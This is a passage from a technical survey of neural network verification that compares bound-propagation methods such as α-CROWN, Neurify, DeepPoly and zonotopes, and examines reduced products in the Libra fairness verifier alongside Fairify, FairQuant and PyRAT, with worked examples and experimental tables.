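| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The last three columns are upper bounds. The exact solver ran for up to an hour per problem and finished within that limit only for the network trained for provable robustness, so its other values may still be too high. The greedy method is an algorithm by Wong and Kolter that bounds each ReLU with one lower and one upper line, as DeepPoly does.

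In the third row, the greedy method overestimates the robust error by at least 37 percentage points, and the full linear program removes only about 10 of them. A product that stays within the barrier can therefore improve on the greedy method by at most about 10 points. For the network trained for provable robustness, the possible improvement is about one point, because the greedy bound is close to the true error.

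In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the smallest change that alters a network's decision on each of ten MNIST and ten CIFAR10 images. For MNIST networks with normal training or training on attacked images, the changes the attack found were 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the verifiers could rule out. The full linear program did not improve much on the greedy method here either.

These figures come from analyzing the whole region once. If a verifier splits the region, the barrier applies to each piece separately, and the triangles shrink with every split. Modestly tighter bounds can then avoid many splits. The experiments do not measure how many splits are avoided, which matters more for Libra.

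### Neurify can pass the barrier

The induction fails for Neurify. Salman and colleagues list Neurify among the methods their framework covers, assuming that its lower and upper lines have the same slope. That assumption holds only where Neurify's two symbolic bounds are identical. In later layers, Wang and colleagues' rule relaxes the symbolic upper bound over that bound's own range, which can begin well above the neuron's minimum.

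A small example shows that this can give a tighter bound than the linear program. Let i vary over [−1, 1] and j over [−10, 1], and let

x = i − 9·ReLU(j) and y = ReLU(x) − 0.835(i − 9j/11).

Always-active neurons carry i and j forward. The true range of x is [−10, 1].

Neurify's lower line for ReLU(j) is j/11, so its upper expression for x is up = i − 9j/11. This expression ranges from −1.818 to 9.182, and Neurify therefore uses

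ReLU(x) ≤ 0.8347(up + 1.818).

Subtracting 0.835·up almost cancels the dependence on the inputs and leaves an upper bound of 1.518 for y. The network attains this value at i = −1 and j = 1, so the bound is exact.

The linear program uses the exact range [−10, 1] for x, so its upper line is r ≤ (x + 10)/11. At i = −1 and j = 0, this line allows r = 9/11 even though x is −1. There, y reaches 0.818 + 0.835 = 1.653, the program's maximum. The program is looser than Neurify because its upper line starts at x = −10, where j = 1, while Neurify's starts at −1.818, the smallest value of the upper expression.

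In a reduced product, Neurify would receive the upper bound 1 for x and draw a flatter line from the same starting point, but the bound on y would still be 1.518. The barrier therefore does not apply to a product that includes Neurify, although one constructed example does not show how often this helps on trained networks. The linear program is tighter in many other cases, including the one-neuron examples, where it is exact and Neurify is not. Salman and colleagues did not include Neurify in their experiments.

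### Choosing the slopes by gradient ascent

The main alternative to combining domains is to improve the slopes used in a single domain. CROWN, like DeepPoly, sets the lower slope of each unstable ReLU by a fixed rule. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that α-CROWN instead treats this slope as a parameter α (λ in the earlier examples) between 0 and 1 and optimises it for the bound the verifier needs. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) had already used gradients to search for better bounding lines.

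For example, to bound r − x/2 from below with x in [−1, 2], DeepPoly starts with λ = 1, which gives −1/2. For slopes λ between 1/2 and 1, the bound is 1/2 − λ, so the gradient points towards smaller slopes. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves λ to 0.9 and the bound to −0.4. After five steps, λ is 0.5 and the bound is 0, which is exact.

α-CROWN can set each ReLU's slope separately, so it can also find the exact bound in a case where Libra's product could not improve on DeepPoly. For y = r₁ + r₂ − x₂, with independent inputs in [−1, 2], the product's lower bound is −1. α-CROWN gets the exact bound of 0 with slope 0 for the first ReLU and slope 1 for the second.

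The lower slopes also affect upper bounds, as x − ReLU(x) shows, so α-CROWN runs the optimisation twice, once for each bound. In this section's first example, α-CROWN could restore λ = 1 after DeepPoly's rule had switched it to 0, and so recover y ≤ 0.

Three of Libra's four domains are special cases of α-CROWN or looser than one:

- DeepPoly is the choice of slopes that the area rule makes.
- With slope 0 everywhere, the result is at least as tight as that of intervals or the symbolic domain, because the upper line never rises above u.
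- Neurify's slope u/(u − l) is also available, but this reproduces Neurify only where its two symbolic bounds are identical. In deeper layers, its separate relaxation is not a choice of α.

*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) states that α-CROWN matches the convex relaxation barrier but cannot break it. With ideal slopes for every intermediate bound, α-CROWN would therefore be at least as tight as any reduced product of intervals, the symbolic domain and DeepPoly. In practice, the search for slopes takes a limited number of gradient steps and may stop before it reaches the best ones.

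The search takes more computation than a reduced product if it also improves the intermediate bounds. Each gradient step then repeats at least one full DeepPoly analysis, so 20 steps take at least as much computation as 20 analyses, while the product runs each domain once. The search can also have many more slopes to optimize. In a network with six hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, one output bound has at most 600 slopes, but giving the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron their own sets of slopes would add as many as 300,000 more.

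The verifier can limit this computation by stopping as soon as it has proved the property, since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound. The computation also suits GPUs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the α,β-CROWN team's description of its tool, which won the competition. The tool optimises intermediate and final bounds jointly on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound. For smaller networks, it also passes α-CROWN's intermediate bounds to an exact solver.

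A reduced product can be used together with optimised slopes. Tighter l and u from another domain would shrink the triangles within which α-CROWN chooses its lines, and Neurify could contribute bounds that no choice of slopes gives.

### Relaxing more than one value at a time

Salman and colleagues attribute part of the barrier to the triangle's treatment of each ReLU's input as a single number between l and u. This ignores which combinations of earlier values produce that number and how the inputs of different ReLUs in the same layer depend on each other.

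A worked example by Singh and colleagues shows the loss. Let x₁ and x₂ vary over [−1, 1], and let r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both ReLUs have the input range [−2, 2], so DeepPoly's upper lines are

r₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and r₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1.

Adding them gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, and hence an upper bound of 3. The triangle program also gives 3, but the true maximum is 2.

One way to get the exact bound is to relax a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it. Since x₁ is at most 1, r₁ is at most 1 + x₂, and likewise r₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these inequalities gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2. Each inequality involves only one ReLU, but it uses the individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops such a tightened single-neuron relaxation. In its experiments, a fast propagation algorithm based on the relaxation proved more than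 the strongest possible algorithm within the barrier.

A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the outputs of several ReLUs jointly and can include r₁ + r₂ ≤ 2 directly as a constraint. The number of ReLU states grows exponentially with the size of a group, so a verifier has to keep groups small or select only the most useful constraints. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes using two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every actual solution satisfies but that removes part of the relaxed region.

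Libra's product cannot pass on such an inequality, but it could still pass on bounds that follow from it. If a later neuron computes r₁ + r₂, a domain with a multi-neuron relaxation can send the upper bound 2 to the other domains.

### Feeding linear constraints back into neuron bounds

Several recent methods use linear constraints to tighten the intervals of neurons before the next relaxation. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* does this by solving optimisation problems for the intermediate layers, aiming to find the tightest possible interval for each neuron.

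α,β-CROWN's addition for 2025, Clip-and-Verify, applies the idea during branch and bound. It removes parts of a region that cannot contain a violation and tightens the intermediate bounds for the rest. A linear lower bound shows how such a removal can work. Suppose a verifier has proved that the correct class leads by at least x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. A violation then requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.5, so neither input can exceed 0.5. The verifier can continue with the box [−1, 0.5] × [−1, 0.5], which has 56% of the original area. The team reports that Clip-and-Verify reduced both problem size and running time by more than half when it verified neural Lyapunov functions, which serve to prove that a control system is stable.

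*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) encloses all of each layer's values in a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Linear programs over this polytope give tighter input ranges for the next layer's ReLUs. The user can choose the directions in which the polytope limits the values, such as those that the next weight matrix amplifies most. More directions give tighter bounds but require more computation.

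Each polytope requires semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that takes much more computation than bound propagation. The paper therefore suggests that a branch-and-bound verifier compute the polytopes only once, for the whole input region. The neuron bounds they give remain valid for every part of the region, so the verifier can reuse them after each split. A reduced product could reuse them too, by intersecting them with its own bounds at every layer.

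## The fairness experiments behind the case for reduced products

Unlike a robustness verifier, Libra uses bounds to decide which parts of the input space are practical to analyze exactly. Mazzucato and Urban therefore compared the domains by how much of the input space Libra can handle with each one and how long this takes, and did not measure the width of the bounds.

### Phase one: splitting the input space

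The first phase starts with the whole input space, runs the chosen domain forward through the network and counts the unstable ReLUs. The user sets two limits. U is the largest number of unstable ReLUs a region may have, and L is the smallest size to which Libra may cut an input's range. What happens to a region depends on its bounds:

- If they prove that the whole region gets one class, the region is fair and needs no further work.
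- If they don't, but at most U ReLUs are unstable, Libra passes the region to the second phase.
- If more than U ReLUs are unstable, Libra halves the region along a randomly chosen non-sensitive input and analyzes both halves.
- If the region would need another cut but has already reached the size L, Libra excludes it.

Libra never splits a sensitive input, because the second phase compares people who differ only in that input, and those people must lie in the same region. Input-space coverage is the share of the input space that Libra does not exclude.

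When Libra analyzes the toy network with intervals, L = 0.25 and U = 2, it halves the range of the first input as before, and only the lower half has few enough unstable ReLUs to pass. It then cuts the upper half at 0.75. The piece from 0.5 to 0.75 has two unstable ReLUs and passes, but the piece from 0.75 to 1 has three and Libra cannot cut it again, so coverage is 75%.

### Phase two: exact backward analysis

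The second phase works backward through the network, once for each class. It starts from the polyhedron of outputs for which that class has the highest score. At an affine layer, it replaces each neuron with its formula. Each unstable ReLU splits the polyhedron in two, so a region can need up to 2ᵁ cases per class. Libra therefore limits the number of unstable ReLUs.

This gives the exact set of inputs in the region that the network assigns to each class. Libra then drops the sensitive inputs from the descriptions of these sets and checks whether the sets for different classes overlap. Where they overlap, changing a sensitive input while keeping the other inputs fixed can change the class. In the toy network, the overlap runs from about 0.535 to 0.993 on the first input, and Mazzucato and Urban report bias in 45.76% of the input space.

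Since the second phase is exact, loose bounds in the first phase can't cause false reports of bias. They only affect coverage and running time.

### What a tighter bound is worth

A tighter bound raises coverage only if it proves that a region has a single class or makes enough ReLUs stable to bring the region within U. Very small differences in bounds can therefore have a large effect on coverage, as the toy network shows if we raise U to 3 and keep L at 0.25.

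With this limit, Libra can pass the whole square on if it uses intervals or the symbolic domain. If it uses DeepPoly or Neurify, it has to split the square because their lower bounds for x₂₁ fall just below zero. The bounds still fall below zero in the piece from 0.75 to 1 after splitting, so Libra excludes that piece and covers only 75%. The reduced product brings coverage back to 100%.

Tighter bounds can also save time, because regions that the first phase settles never reach the expensive second phase. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, which introduced Libra, gives figures for a network with 20 ReLUs trained on Japanese credit data. With L = 0.25 and U = 8, the results were:

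| Domain | Coverage | Regions passed to phase two | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 96.07% | 761 | 1h 7m |
| Symbolic domain | 99.72% | 247 | 1h 4m |
| DeepPoly | 99.98% | 177 | 23m |

The saving is not guaranteed. With L = 0.5 and U = 4, the analysis took 8 seconds with intervals, because they covered only 15.28% and passed on no regions. With DeepPoly, it covered 69.79% and took over three minutes.

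### Tuning L and U automatically

The best values of L and U depend on the network and are hard to guess, so the 2021 version of Libra can start with strict limits and relax them as needed. Whenever a region exceeds the current limits, Libra by default alternates between raising U by one and halving L, until it reaches the user's maximum for U and minimum for L. In the toy example with U = 2, raising U to 3 includes the quarter that was excluded.

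To cover the entire input space of a network with 20 ReLUs, Mazzucato and Urban started with the strictest limits, L = 1 and U = 0, and gradually relaxed them. With every domain, the limits settled at L = 1/64 and U = 6. When they started directly from those values, the analysis had not finished after six days, and they stopped it. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that with U = 6 from the start, Libra sends large regions with up to six unstable ReLUs to the next stage, when it would otherwise have split them into easier ones first.

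### Results on the Adult data

The main experiments use the Adult dataset, which records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive input. The five networks have 10 to 45 ReLUs and come from the first Libra paper. Their training data had no gender bias in Libra's sense, because it contained only the records of the larger gender group and a copy of each with the other gender and the same income class. Any bias that Libra finds must therefore have come from training.

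Mazzucato and Urban ran each analysis five times, because Libra chooses its splits at random, and report the averages. The product combines DeepPoly, Neurify and the symbolic domain. With L = 0.5 and U = 5, coverage and running time were:

| ReLUs | Intervals | Symbolic domain | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.81% (6m 32s) | 98.72% (4m 52s) | 98.37% (3m 23s) | 98.51% (4m 27s) | 99.44% (4m 40s) |
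| 12 | 69.10% (4m 53s) | 76.70% (2m 27s) | 66.39% (2m 0s) | 64.58% (1m 31s) | 77.29% (2m 30s) |
| 20 | 41.01% (4m 8s) | 56.11% (9m 7s) | 56.10% (3m 43s) | 53.06% (3m 53s) | 68.23% (8m 9s) |
| 40 | 0.35% (1m 3s) | 34.72% (7m 2s) | 38.69% (37m 16s) | 41.22% (10m 33s) | 51.18% (38m 27s) |
| 45 | 1.74% (50s) | 43.78% (3m 42s) | 51.21% (5m 14s) | 50.59% (5m 10s) | 55.53% (6m 22s) |

The product has the highest coverage on every network. Its lead over the best single domain is less than one percentage point on the two smallest networks, but 12.1 points at 20 ReLUs, 10.0 at 40 and 4.3 at 45. At 12 ReLUs, even plain intervals cover more than DeepPoly or Neurify.

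Coverage generally falls as networks grow, partly because U stays at 5. This allows half the ReLUs to be unstable in the smallest network, but only one in eight in the network with 40. The network's shape also matters. The one with 45 ReLUs has nine narrow layers and is easier to cover than the one with 40, which has four wider layers.

A second experiment varied L and U for the network with 20 ReLUs:

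| L | U | Intervals | Symbolic domain | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 37.88% (36s) | 48.78% (42s) | 49.01% (1m 35s) | 46.49% (32s) | 59.20% (1m 58s) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 41.01% (4m 8s) | 56.11% (9m 10s) | 56.15% (3m 47s) | 53.06% (3m 57s) | 68.23% (8m 16s) |
| 0.25 | 3 | 70.62% (5m 49s) | 83.63% (5m 55s) | 81.82% (5m 20s) | 81.40% (5m 20s) | 87.04% (7m 12s) |
| 0.25 | 5 | 83.06% (26m 43s) | 91.67% (21m 8s) | 91.58% (22m 8s) | 92.33% (25m 54s) | 95.48% (21m 58s) |

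Among the three more elaborate single domains, DeepPoly leads in both rows with L = 0.5, the symbolic domain leads at L = 0.25 and U = 3, and Neurify leads at L = 0.25 and U = 5. The product beats all three, by 10 to 12 points at L = 0.5 and by just over 3 at L = 0.25. More splitting makes the regions smaller, which leaves less for the product to improve.

The third experiment used auto-tuning to cover the whole input space of the same network. These are the times for three of the five CPU counts that Mazzucato and Urban tested, with 64 counting virtual CPUs:

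| CPUs | Intervals | Symbolic domain | DeepPoly | Neurify | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19h 20m | 7h 39m | 7h 55m | 8h 20m | 6h 43m |
| 16 | 6h 3m | 2h 21m | 2h 28m | 2h 30m | 2h 4m |
| 64 | 3h 37m | 1h 29m | 1h 29m | 1h 31m | 1h 12m |

The product was fastest at every CPU count, taking on average about 14% less time than the symbolic domain, the fastest single domain. Libra found about 95% of the input space to be fair. Its estimates of the biased share range from 4.41% to 5.46%, although the true share is the same in every run. The estimates vary because Libra measures each biased region by the size of a box around it, and the boxes depend on how it splits the space.

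### Are the differences between domains real?

Some of the gaps between domains are too small to mean anything. The setting L = 0.5 and U = 5 for 20 ReLUs appears in both coverage tables. DeepPoly's coverage differs by 0.05 points between the tables and the other four figures are identical, so the symbolic domain leads DeepPoly by 0.01 points in the first table and trails it by 0.04 in the second. Mazzucato and Urban give no variances, but these repeated entries suggest that the random splits have little effect at this setting.

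The larger gaps are therefore unlikely to be noise. At 12 ReLUs, the symbolic domain leads DeepPoly by 10 points and Neurify by 12, but at 45 it trails both by about 7. DeepPoly leads Neurify by 3 points at 20 ReLUs and trails it by 2.5 at 40. So the finding that no domain always gives the best coverage does not depend on the close results. The one-neuron example proves the corresponding claim about bounds.

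It is less clear how far the figures reflect the domains and how far their implementations. The first Libra paper analyzed networks of the same sizes with L = 0.5, and with U = 4 and U = 6 instead of 5. For the symbolic domain, the 2021 results fall between the two earlier ones, as one would expect. For DeepPoly on the two largest networks, they are far higher:

| ReLUs | Domain | U = 4 (first paper) | U = 5 (2021) | U = 6 (first paper) |
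|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Symbolic domain | 34.62% | 34.72% | 34.76% |
| 40 | DeepPoly | 26.39% | 38.69% | 26.74% |
| 45 | Symbolic domain | 41.98% | 43.78% | 45.00% |
| 45 | DeepPoly | 36.60% | 51.21% | 38.06% |

A change in Libra's implementation of DeepPoly would explain this pattern, though Mazzucato and Urban do not mention one. The jump is about as large as the product's biggest gain over a single domain. It also puts DeepPoly ahead of the symbolic domain on both networks, reversing the order in the first paper.

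The results also depend on the dataset. On the Japanese credit network, which also has four layers of five ReLUs, *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* found DeepPoly's coverage at least as high as the symbolic domain's at all 16 settings. The 2021 comparison covers only one dataset and one network of each size. Its five repetitions show how much the splits vary, but not how much retraining the networks would change the results.

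### What the product costs, and what causes the gain

Mazzucato and Urban call the extra running time "very modest", referring to the network with 40 ReLUs, where the product took 38m 27s and DeepPoly took 37m 16s. They chose DeepPoly because it had the best coverage among the domains in the first version of Libra. But Neurify, which they added in the same paper, covered more than DeepPoly in 10m 33s. The product covers 10 points more than Neurify and takes 3.6 times as long.

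A user could instead spend that extra time on a smaller L. On the network with 20 ReLUs, the product covered 68.23% in about 8 minutes with L = 0.5 and U = 5. With L = 0.25 and U = 3, each domain on its own covered more than that in less than 6 minutes, and even intervals reached 70.62%. For this network, choosing a better L raised coverage more than switching to the product did.

A fairer test compares the domains at similar times or at equal coverage. At L = 0.25 and U = 5, the product covered about 4 points more than the symbolic domain and DeepPoly in about the same time, and it was faster and more precise than Neurify. In the runs to full coverage, it took 12% to 18% less time than the symbolic domain. These are the most convincing results for the product, but they are smaller than the 12-point gains in coverage, and they all come from one network with 20 ReLUs.

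The experiments also don't show which part of the product produces the gain. Mazzucato and Urban state that their combination of three domains is the most precise of all possible products, but they give no figures for the others. The software that Mazzucato and Urban released with the paper offers five products of two domains. Two of them would be especially informative:

- Intervals with DeepPoly would show how much of the gain comes from supplying a missing lower bound of 0.
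- Neurify with the symbolic domain would show whether DeepPoly is worth its running time. On the network with 40 ReLUs, each of these two domains alone took less than a third of DeepPoly's time.

The experiments also lack a comparison in which the domains exchange no bounds. Libra could run the three domains separately on each region and accept the region if any one of them brings it within the limits. This might cover more than the best single domain, because different domains may succeed on different regions. Only the coverage beyond that would be due to the reduction step.

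### The argument for wider use

Mazzucato and Urban found that none of the three domains is always the most precise, and on that basis they "argue for using reduced products of abstract domains also in other contexts". They give local robustness and functional properties as examples. The paper tests neither, so their evidence comes from the fairness results.

Coverage is an imperfect guide to how much the product would help other verifiers. Libra benefits whenever the product makes a ReLU stable and so brings a region within U, but a single-pass robustness verifier benefits only if the output bounds also become tight enough to prove the property. In the toy network, the product makes x₂₁ stable and can raise coverage by 25 percentage points, but it hardly changes the bounds on the difference between the class scores.

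On larger networks, however, coverage may be a better guide. In the first paper's run with 40 ReLUs and U = 4, only one of the 768 regions covered by the symbolic domain needed the second phase. For the others, the output bounds were enough to show that the region had a single class, and a robustness verifier must prove the same about its region. Mazzucato and Urban do not say how many regions each phase settled in the 2021 runs, but if those runs were similar, most of the product's gain at 40 ReLUs came from tighter output bounds.

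The size of the regions may also affect which domain does best. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* tested whether networks trained on criminal-risk data depend on the number of prior offences, for one sixth of the input space. On the models trained with deliberately biased data, the median time was 1h 34m with DeepPoly, 3h 33m with the symbolic domain and 3h 51m with intervals. The paper attributes DeepPoly's advantage on small parts of the input space to its design for local robustness. Robustness regions are usually far smaller than one sixth of the input space, so a product may add less to a single domain there.

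The 2021 experiments also did not include large networks. The first version of Libra had analyzed networks with up to 1,280 ReLUs, although it could finish the largest only on small parts of the input space. For a network with 320 ReLUs, the symbolic domain covered 24.26% of the whole input space, DeepPoly covered 0.017% and intervals covered none. Mazzucato and Urban limited their comparison to small networks because the benefits of the new version are clearer there.

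### Fairify

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), a later fairness verifier, instead combines intervals with the logic solver Z3. Its basic definition of individual fairness matches Libra's dependency fairness, but it can also check stricter versions in which the two people being compared may differ slightly in other attributes, such as age. If it finds a violation, it returns the two inputs as a counterexample.

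Fairify divides the input space into boxes in advance, computes interval bounds for every neuron in each box and removes the neurons that are always inactive. It then uses Z3 to check each remaining neuron separately and find more inactive ones. In Biswas and Rajan's description, this check uses only the previous layer's bounds. Interval arithmetic already computes the exact range of a single weighted sum from those bounds, so the check should add little. Symbolic bounds could find more inactive neurons, but Fairify does not use them. Finally, Fairify encodes two copies of the reduced network in Z3 and searches for two inputs that differ in the protected attribute and get different classes.

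If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also removes neurons that were inactive in 1,000 simulated runs and whose values look small. A proof then applies only to the reduced network, so the developer would have to deploy that network to benefit from the guarantee.

On its own, Z3 settled one of 25 test networks within 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 of them within 30 minutes each, in every case by finding a counterexample. Fairify can also prove a network fair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), a paper on training fair networks, used it to check its networks before training and reports that they were fair over the entire input space.

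Five of the 25 networks have the same layer sizes as Libra's and, according to Biswas and Rajan, come from the Libra papers. Fairify's coverage on them was between 0% and 4.63%, far below Libra's. Biswas and Rajan attribute this to a different property, a less powerful machine and a different set-up. Fairify also worked through only 9 to 741 of the 16,000 boxes on each network before its time ran out. Its pruning removed between 11% and 29% of the neurons in these five networks, compared with 49% or more in the other 20.

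### FairQuant

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) relies on bounds alone. It uses symbolic intervals with the ReLU relaxation from Neurify and analyzes each region twice, for example once for men and once for women. The networks have a single output whose sign determines the class. If both output ranges are positive or both are negative, the region is fair. If one is positive and the other negative, every person in the region is treated unfairly. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the region.

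Fixing the protected attribute in each run removes one source of looseness, since Libra's first phase has to bound the output for all values of that attribute together. Like ReluVal, FairQuant halves the input it estimates to have the most influence on the output, whereas Libra picks one at random. FairQuant stops after 20 splits, or from the 15th onward if it finds a counterexample among up to ten random samples, and reports the remaining region as undecided.

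FairQuant was much faster than Fairify and certified a larger share of the input space on all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested. The results for the five networks with Libra's layer sizes were:

| ReLUs | Fairify: certified fair | FairQuant: certified fair | FairQuant: time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 66.50% | 11.18s |
| 12 | 0.64% | 91.13% | 3.50s |
| 20 | 0.03% | 87.65% | 5.01s |
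| 40 | 0% | 58.01% | 36.44s |
| 45 | 0.02% | 70.82% | 0.91s |

Fairify ran for at least 30 minutes on each of these networks. Kim and colleagues did not run Libra. They write that its computationally demanding pre-analysis limits it, and that a network with 20 hidden neurons takes several hours even on multiple CPUs. But the pre-analysis is Libra's first phase, which takes less computation than the rest, and those hours produced an exact answer for the whole input space. FairQuant left 12.34% of the input space undecided on its network of that size.

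The percentages are not directly comparable with Libra's either. Libra's coverage includes regions where it finds bias, while FairQuant's percentage includes only inputs it proves fair. The networks probably differ too, since Kim and colleagues list 13 inputs for theirs and Libra's have 23. FairQuant's times are still impressive, because it ran on a machine with two CPUs, while Libra's coverage experiments took minutes on 32 cores. The choice of domain can't be the only reason for the difference, because FairQuant is written in C and Libra in Python, and FairQuant has no exact second phase.

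Neither tool uses a reduced product. Kim and colleagues note that other ReLU approximations, such as DeepPoly's, could replace the one they chose. A reduced product could also replace it. FairQuant decides each region from its output bounds alone, so adding a product to it would test more directly than Libra whether sharing bounds between domains tightens the output bounds.

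## Combined domains for local robustness and functional properties

If the bounds prove that a ReLU is stable, the verifier needs neither a relaxation nor a case split for it, whatever property it is checking. This part of the fairness result therefore also applies to local robustness and functional properties. Each additional ReLU that a product proves stable halves the maximum number of cases in an exact analysis.

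The input regions are very different, however. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and a functional property may let several of them vary over most of their range. A network that classifies colour images from the CIFAR-100 dataset has 3,072 inputs, and a robustness property lets each of them change only slightly. Halving every input range once gives 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and 2³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-100, so splitting the inputs is practical for control networks, while verifiers of image networks usually split on ReLUs. A product helps on a control network if it leaves fewer boxes to analyze, and on an image network if it fixes ReLUs or tightens the output bounds enough to avoid splits.

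PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, checks both local robustness and functional properties and can run several domains at once. Its domains include intervals and a version of DeepPoly, but it relies mainly on zonotopes. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) name Libra as another tool that combines domains to gain precision.

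### How zonotopes bound a ReLU

The zonotope domain writes every neuron as a centre β plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1:

x = β + α₁ε₁ + … + αₘεₘ.

The domain records dependencies between neurons by having them share these symbols. A neuron's range is β ± (|α₁| + … + |αₘ|).

For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], PyRAT uses the rule from the earlier verifier DeepZ, which adds one new symbol:

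r = ax + b/2 + (b/2)ε, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l).

As ε goes from −1 to 1, r moves from the line ax up to the line ax + b. These are the same two parallel lines that Neurify uses for a neuron with a single range [l, u]. Like the symbolic domain's fresh variable, ε can cancel later, but r also contains the term ax, which keeps part of the link between r and x.

For x in [−1, 2], the domain starts with x = 0.5 + 1.5ε₁. The rule gives a = b = 2/3, and hence

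r = 2/3 + ε₁ + ε₂/3.

The range of this expression is [−2/3, 2].

Every unstable ReLU adds a symbol, and the time each operation takes grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons times the number of symbols. PyRAT can merge symbols to save time, which gives a looser but still sound result.

### Intervals alongside zonotopes

Intervals give the exact output range of the same ReLU, [0, 2], because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its smallest and largest outputs occur at the ends of the input range. The zonotope's lower line, however, falls below zero for negative inputs, as Neurify's does.

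PyRAT therefore runs intervals by default in every analysis, whatever other domains the user selects, and intersects the ranges.

The intersection of a zonotope and a box is usually not a zonotope, so the zonotope can't absorb the better range directly. The range can still help at the next ReLU, where it provides tighter values of l and u. The earlier example with two ReLUs in a row shows the effect. Let z = ReLU(x) and p = ReLU(z), with x in [−1, 2]:

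| Analysis | z | p | x − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | [−2/3, 2] | [−1/2, 2] | [−3/2, 1] |
| Zonotopes with shared interval bounds | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2/3] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 0] |

An analysis with zonotopes alone treats the second ReLU as unstable and adds a third noise symbol. The interval bound z ≥ 0 shows that this ReLU is active, so p keeps the expression of z and the lower bound of x − p becomes exact. Intervals alone would give x − p the range [−3, 2].

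### Constrained zonotopes

PyRAT's constrained zonotopes keep the expression for r and add the two inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x, written as constraints on the noise symbols. These inequalities and the upper line form the triangle relaxation.

The drawback is that adding up absolute values no longer gives the tightest range, because some combinations of noise symbols now violate a constraint. Finding the exact range takes a linear program. PyRAT instead gives each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0. If constraint k has the form Aₖ₁ε₁ + … + Aₖₘεₘ + bₖ ≥ 0, then

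β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|

is a valid lower bound for every choice of multipliers. PyRAT looks for good ones by gradient ascent and can stop at any point without losing soundness.

For the ReLU above, the constraint r ≥ 0 is 2/3 + ε₁ + ε₂/3 ≥ 0. With a multiplier λ between 0 and 1, the lower bound of r simplifies to −(2/3)(1 − λ). The bound is −2/3 at λ = 0 (the same as the plain zonotope's), −1/3 at λ = 1/2, and 0 at λ = 1, which is exact.

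When all its multipliers are optimal, this domain reaches the convex relaxation barrier, so adding intervals, the symbolic domain or DeepPoly helps only if the gradient search stopped early. This approach uses one richer domain instead of several simple ones to get the same information.

PyRAT also has hybrid zonotopes, which add noise symbols that can only be −1 or 1. These symbols encode the two states of each ReLU, so hybrid zonotopes can describe the network exactly. The hard step is then bounding the outputs at the end of the analysis, which requires a mixed-integer solver.

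### PyRAT's results

Lemesle and colleagues compared the domains on four sets of problems, with and without branch and bound. The smallest is a network that detects failures of the mooring lines that hold an offshore platform in place. It has seven inputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons, and the four functional properties allow large changes in the inputs. Between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs are unstable at the start. The number of analyses below is the total over the four properties:

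| Method | Properties proved | Analyses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 0 | 4 | 0.13s |
| Constrained zonotopes | 0 | 4 | 0.19s |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 14,124 | 94.88s |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 4,576 | 140.49s |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 4 | 2,300 | 95.25s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | – | 6.28s |

When PyRAT splits inputs, constrained zonotopes need about a third as many analyses as plain zonotopes, but each analysis takes about 0.03 seconds instead of 0.006, so the tighter domain is slower overall. Likewise, a reduced product that doubles the time per analysis saves time only if it cuts the number of boxes by more than half. Adding intervals to another domain slows each analysis far less, so a much smaller reduction is enough.

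The other three sets come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. ACAS Xu contributes 186 problems: four properties on each of the 45 networks, and six more on one network each. LinearizeNN has 60 problems about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. It has only four inputs, but up to 500 of its ReLUs are unstable. The CIFAR-100 set asks for local robustness around 100 images, on a network with 2.5 million parameters. PyRAT proved the following numbers of properties:

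| Method | LinearizeNN (60) | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 58 | 133 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 58 | 138 | 8 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting ReLUs | 19 | 83 | 32 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 11 | 22 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, constrained zonotopes with input splitting also found 47 counterexamples, which leaves one of the 186 problems open.

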